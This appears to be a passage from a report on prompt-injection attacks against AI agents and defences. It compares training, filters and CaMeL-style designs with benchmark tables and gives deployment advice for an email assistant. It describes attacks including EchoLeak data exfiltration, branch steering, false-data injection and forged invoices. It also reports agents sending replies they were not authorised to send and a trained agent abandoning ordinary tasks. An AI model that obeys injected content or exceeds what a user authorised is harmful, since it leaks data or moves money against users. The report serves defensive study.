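Suppose people use a system N times, each use fails with probability p, and a failure leads to a public report with probability q. The expected number of reports is

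N × p × q

An outsider usually knows only the number of reports. In this invented example, three very different systems each produce ten:

| Uses | Chance of failure per use | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The most fragile system fails 10,000 times as often per use as the most reliable one. For attacks, the number of attempts matters more than the number of uses, but it is even harder to find out because nobody reports a malicious email that an assistant ignored. Organisers of public competitions can calculate a success rate because they log every attempt.

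People may report only a very small share of failures. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot's answer hid the role of the attacker's email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent, in which the stolen data went out from the service's own servers. The user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might therefore have recorded nothing. The researchers reported that this attack succeeded every time in controlled tests, but that figure doesn't measure how often anyone tried it on a real victim.

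The school bus investigation shows how a count of incidents can mislead without a measure of how much the cars drove. If cars passed 8 stopped buses in the 1 million miles before a software fix and 12 in the 6 million miles after it, 60% of the incidents would have happened after the fix, even though the rate fell from 8 to 2 per million miles. Waymo's real mileage near school buses may be very different. But its cars had almost a year on the road between the installation date and the start of NHTSA's inquiry, and people may have watched for incidents more closely once the problem was known. To judge how much the fix helped, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

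An absence of failure reports limits the estimated failure rate only if the number of uses and the share of failures reported are known. If people notice and report every failure, 3,000 uses with no reports suggest a failure rate below about 0.1%. If they report only one failure in ten, the limit rises to about 1%. Neither figure is public for most deployed RL agents, so an absence of reports sets no limit on how often they fail.

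## Tests of protections and what they imply for deployment

Developers can protect an AI agent by training the model to ignore injected instructions, by filtering what it reads, or by limiting what it can do. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared all three on the AgentDojo test set with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE is the paper's own training method, PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters, and CaMeL is a design that keeps outside text away from the part of the agent that makes plans.

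| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (limits) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

All four protections stopped most of the attacks, but with the filters or CaMeL the agent finished fewer of the user's tasks while under attack. Without an attack, the differences were small, and the agent completed between 56 and 63 of the 97 tasks.

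The attacks in this comparison were written in advance, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had defeated similar protections. The table is therefore better evidence of the protections' drawbacks than of their security.

### Training the model

Adversarial training of a language model usually starts from a collection of successful attacks. Its benefit depends on whether the model also learns to resist attacks outside that collection.

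*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this on models that score texts, for example by their relevance to a search. Failure is easy to define for these models, because an irrelevant text should never outscore a relevant one. The table shows results for rerankers, which sort search results. An attack that swaps words succeeds if it moves an irrelevant text into first place, and an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence succeeds if it raises the score of a relevant text.

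| Training | Word swaps that succeeded | Average steps needed | Insertions that succeeded | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| On word swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| On insertions | 100% | 52 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combined methods | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on word swaps nearly tripled the attacker's work but didn't help against inserted sentences. Training on insertions almost eliminated the insertion problem but made word-swap attacks slightly easier. Combined training helped against both and did not reduce ranking quality. In reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during RL, however, training on insertions also made word-swap attacks harder. A developer who hardens a model against one family of attacks therefore can't assume that it resists another. These results don't test prompt injection, because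 scoring models don't carry out instructions.

A similar problem explains a finding from the PIPETTE study that made news in November 2026, that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. PIPETTE used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models trained with RL to write injections. Each generator attacked two small models on 560 practice cases. The researchers then trained the models on the attacks that had worked, either with RL or by having the model copy examples of good behaviour. The table shows how often the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked the resulting agents. It also includes a third collection of training attacks, from PIPETTE's own generator.

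| Agent | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Attacks collected on Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

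Training on PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four setups. This compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made an agent worse than an untrained one. The test was also small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the largest gap is 19 hijacked cases against 11, out of 40, and that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. The other three gaps are one or two cases each.

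A large collection of attacks can still be good for training. PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best defence in every setup. He and colleagues think that variety matters more than number. A generator that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it in new words. PIPETTE's generator earns extra reward for a successful attack whose strategy is not yet in the collection. Its collection covered more of the strategies in unfamiliar attacks, but a language model judged the coverage, and nobody has checked the model's judgments against people's.

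Training can also make an agent much worse at ordinary tasks. After being trained to copy good behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15 of the 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. The agent probably learns to give up whenever something in its input looks like an instruction. RL reduced performance less, but it gave one reward for a whole task, so an agent that ignored the injection and then stopped early got the same reward as one that obeyed it.

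PIPETTE's full method therefore gives feedback on each token. While the agent writes, the software calculates how likely each token would be if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

r = log [P(token | ignore) / P(token | obey)]

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, r is log 3, about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely, whereas a negative r makes it less likely. The method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 of the 97 tasks.

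The full method held up fairly well when attackers could revise their injections about 250 times. The strongest search's success rate fell from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10.0% on gpt-oss-20b. An older trained defence left the rate on Qwen3.6-27B at 30.0%. But the attacks were written by a small language model with no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, and there were only 40 cases. The 5.0% figure represents two successes, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. The researchers also trained for only one round, and in Go a new adversary beat a network that had been hardened over nine rounds.

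### Filtering the input

A filter is usually a small classifier that scores each piece of outside material before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the material or stops the task. Developers like filters because they can add one without changing the model.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested how filters behave inside an agent by running the tool calls that correctly solve each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. These runs had no attacker, so every output was harmless and every alarm was false. Liu then added injections and measured how many each filter caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs. The table shows results for four of the fifteen filters. The false alarms and interrupted tasks were measured on AgentDojo at each filter's normal threshold. The last column is for BIPIA, an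 older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

| Filter | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks interrupted | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

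A company that chose its filter by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at this threshold. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught these instructions in τ-bench no more often than unfamiliar ones (52.1% against 55.8%). Training on inputs of the same form as the test inputs did help. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, and it did best on both agent benchmarks without having seen their attacks.

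False alarms are a serious problem because injections are rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 carries an injection, and a filter catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, the filter would catch 82 of the 100 injections but also flag 999 harmless outputs, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. Some filters are far worse. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but flagged 82.4% of harmless ones, while another flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections.

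Studies differ on how much false alarms disrupt an agent's tasks. By Liu's count, PIGuard would interrupt 58 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but the agent that He and colleagues protected with PIGuard completed 62. Liu counts a task as interrupted if PIGuard flags any output in it, even a message confirming a password change. An agent can often finish its task without such a message. The teams may also have formatted the outputs differently. In one of Liu's tests, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%.

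All of Liu's attacks came from existing benchmarks, so detection rates against an attacker who adapts would be no higher than these. Filters also perform poorly on attacks that contain no command. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, two versions of Prompt Guard did about as well as chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed the user's authority from similar emails that didn't.

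### Limiting what the agent can do

Training and filtering both rely on a model to judge hostile text correctly. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses ordinary software to limit the damage when that judgment is wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send Julie a summary.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the outside material. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
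2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the notes as a variable, and the planning model never sees what the variable contains.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The software records that the summary came from the notes, and keeps such a record for every value in the program.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks a security policy, for instance that a confidential document may go only to people who already have access to it.

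If the notes contain an instruction to send them to a stranger, the second model may try to obey it and write an odd summary. But the model can't send anything, and the program still has only one recipient, Julie. In other tasks, the recipient's address may come from outside material. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how the policy check can stop the transfer if an attacker has altered that address.

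The protection can break when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. This allowed an injection in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

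Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into a message, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which it can use but can't see. The software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
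|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL on each agent provided most of the protection in this test, and Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks in 4,745 cases. The benchmark's attacks are also too weak to test the newest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unaided. The better reason to trust Multi-CaMeL is its design, which blocks attacks of this type however persuasively they are worded. This holds only if the software tracks every dependency, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can miss some. A value may keep its trusted label even when untrusted data determined which value the program chose.

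On a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points compared with no protection, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. For the two strongest models the losses were smaller, 13.4 points for CaMeL and another 0.85 for Multi-CaMeL. Most of the failures happened because the planner has to fix its program before any data is available. A CaMeL agent therefore can't add a step, as an ordinary agent could, when the first tool's output shows that the task needs one.

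This restriction is a much bigger problem when an agent operates a computer through the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 in AgentDojo, and the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

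### What such a design leaves open

CaMeL limits an agent to the actions in a fixed plan, but outside data still fills in the details and can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, a plan for using a website may include closing the cookie notice if one appears. In Foerster and colleagues' attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it without departing from the plan.

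*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that sets limits in advance for each branch, such as which web requests the agent may make. The defence blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases from four published benchmarks.

An attacker may not need to give the agent a command. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a payment in which the agent follows the user's plan exactly but takes the account number from the attacker. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested false data that a model mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. Against current agent defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

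CaMeL's policies can catch some of these cases if someone has written the right policy. For example, a rule that allows payments only to saved accounts would block a payment to the altered account number. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues both turned such policies off in their tests, so they measured only the effect of separating plan from data. False values may explain some of the 1.7% of attacks that got past CaMeL in He and colleagues' comparison.

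CaMeL's design does not cover some other failures. *SPA* points out that the planner reads the descriptions of its tools, so a hostile description reaches it directly. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds that an agent has to read outside material to make many decisions, and misleading material can distort its judgment without looking like an instruction. The flawed arguments that overturned Jev's decisions worked this way. CaMeL also offers no protection when the planner misunderstands an honest request.

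### An assistant that reads outside email

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads its customers' email. It could let the assistant draft replies, send them or make payments. Any stranger can write to these inboxes, so the company should assume that some emails are hostile and decide on each permission separately.

If the system is only allowed to draft, the most likely failure is a misleading summary or reply, such as the summary in the second prompt injection competition that left out an urgent email. Drafting can also leak data if the user's software makes web requests automatically, as in EchoLeak. The company should show drafts as plain text, block automatic requests to outside addresses, and link each claim in a summary to the email it came from.

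Before releasing an email assistant, a developer should measure how often a planted email causes it to change a draft or hide another message, and how often users notice. The developer should run the same tests with long, confusing threads and no attacker, since those can mislead a model too. The tests should also check whether the assistant warns users about suspicious emails, because training a model to resist injections can make it less likely to report them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, an ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of injected emails when asked to report anything suspicious, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, flagged 54.6%.

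An assistant with permission to send email may reply when the user never asked it to, or pass private information to a stranger. The same paper tested requests that authorised the assistant only to read, such as summarising emails. The ordinary model sent a reply anyway in about half of the cases, and SecAlign, which was trained against injected commands, did so in more than 85%. That training evidently did not teach it what the user had allowed. Against one email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack that manipulated the assistant's understanding of the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time.

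Software outside the model should therefore decide when the assistant can send messages. If the user asks for a summary, the assistant should have no sending tool during that task. If the user asks for a reply, the software can limit recipients to people already in the conversation and require approval for attachments and new addresses. The drawback is that a manager's genuine approval, quoted in an email, no longer counts until the user confirms it.

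The company should count the unauthorised messages the assistant sends per attacked task, including those it later admits to. The attackers in these tests should know the design and be able to try repeatedly. The company also needs to measure how many legitimate replies the restrictions block and how often they require approval, because people who see too many requests may approve them without reading.

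If the assistant can make payments, the most worrying failure is paying an ordinary-looking invoice with the wrong account number. The invoice contains no command for a filter to detect, and the user may well have asked the assistant to pay it. A confidence threshold is not enough either, because Jev often assigned high confidence to answers that an attacker had changed. Account numbers should come from a list that the customer has approved, and a person should confirm any change through a channel other than email. The confirmation screen should take the payee and amount from the payment system, not from the assistant's summary.

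A spending limit caps losses even if every other protection fails. If the assistant can pay at most €500 a day without approval, a hijacked assistant can lose at most €500 a day. The release tests should include forged invoices, altered account numbers and false claims of approval, none containing injected commands. Testers should report the money lost, the number of wrong payments, the share of altered invoices that human approvers catch and the share of genuine invoices that the system delays.

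On this evidence, the company could reasonably release drafting first and add sending once the restrictions have held up under adaptive testing. The assistant could prepare payments, but it should not complete a payment to a new or changed account by itself. Training and a well-chosen filter are still worthwhile at every level, because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the restrictions.

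### What guidance and law require

Voluntary US government guidance is similar. NIST's 2025 guidance says current protections against prompt injection are incomplete. It suggests that designers assume an injection can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material, and mentions giving different models different permissions. For tests of agents, CAISI recommends adapting the attacks to the system, repeating them, and reporting results for each harmful task as well as the average.

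Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, such as inputs designed to make a model fail.

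Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and requires no specific protection. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they define beforehand, so the results depend heavily on the threat model and attacks each provider chooses.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, for systems with high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

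Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. That testing covers the model, so a company that builds an assistant on it still has to test the assistant's permissions and tools. An ordinary email assistant probably falls outside the high-risk category, but if an employer used it to filter job applications, Article 15 would generally apply from December 2027.
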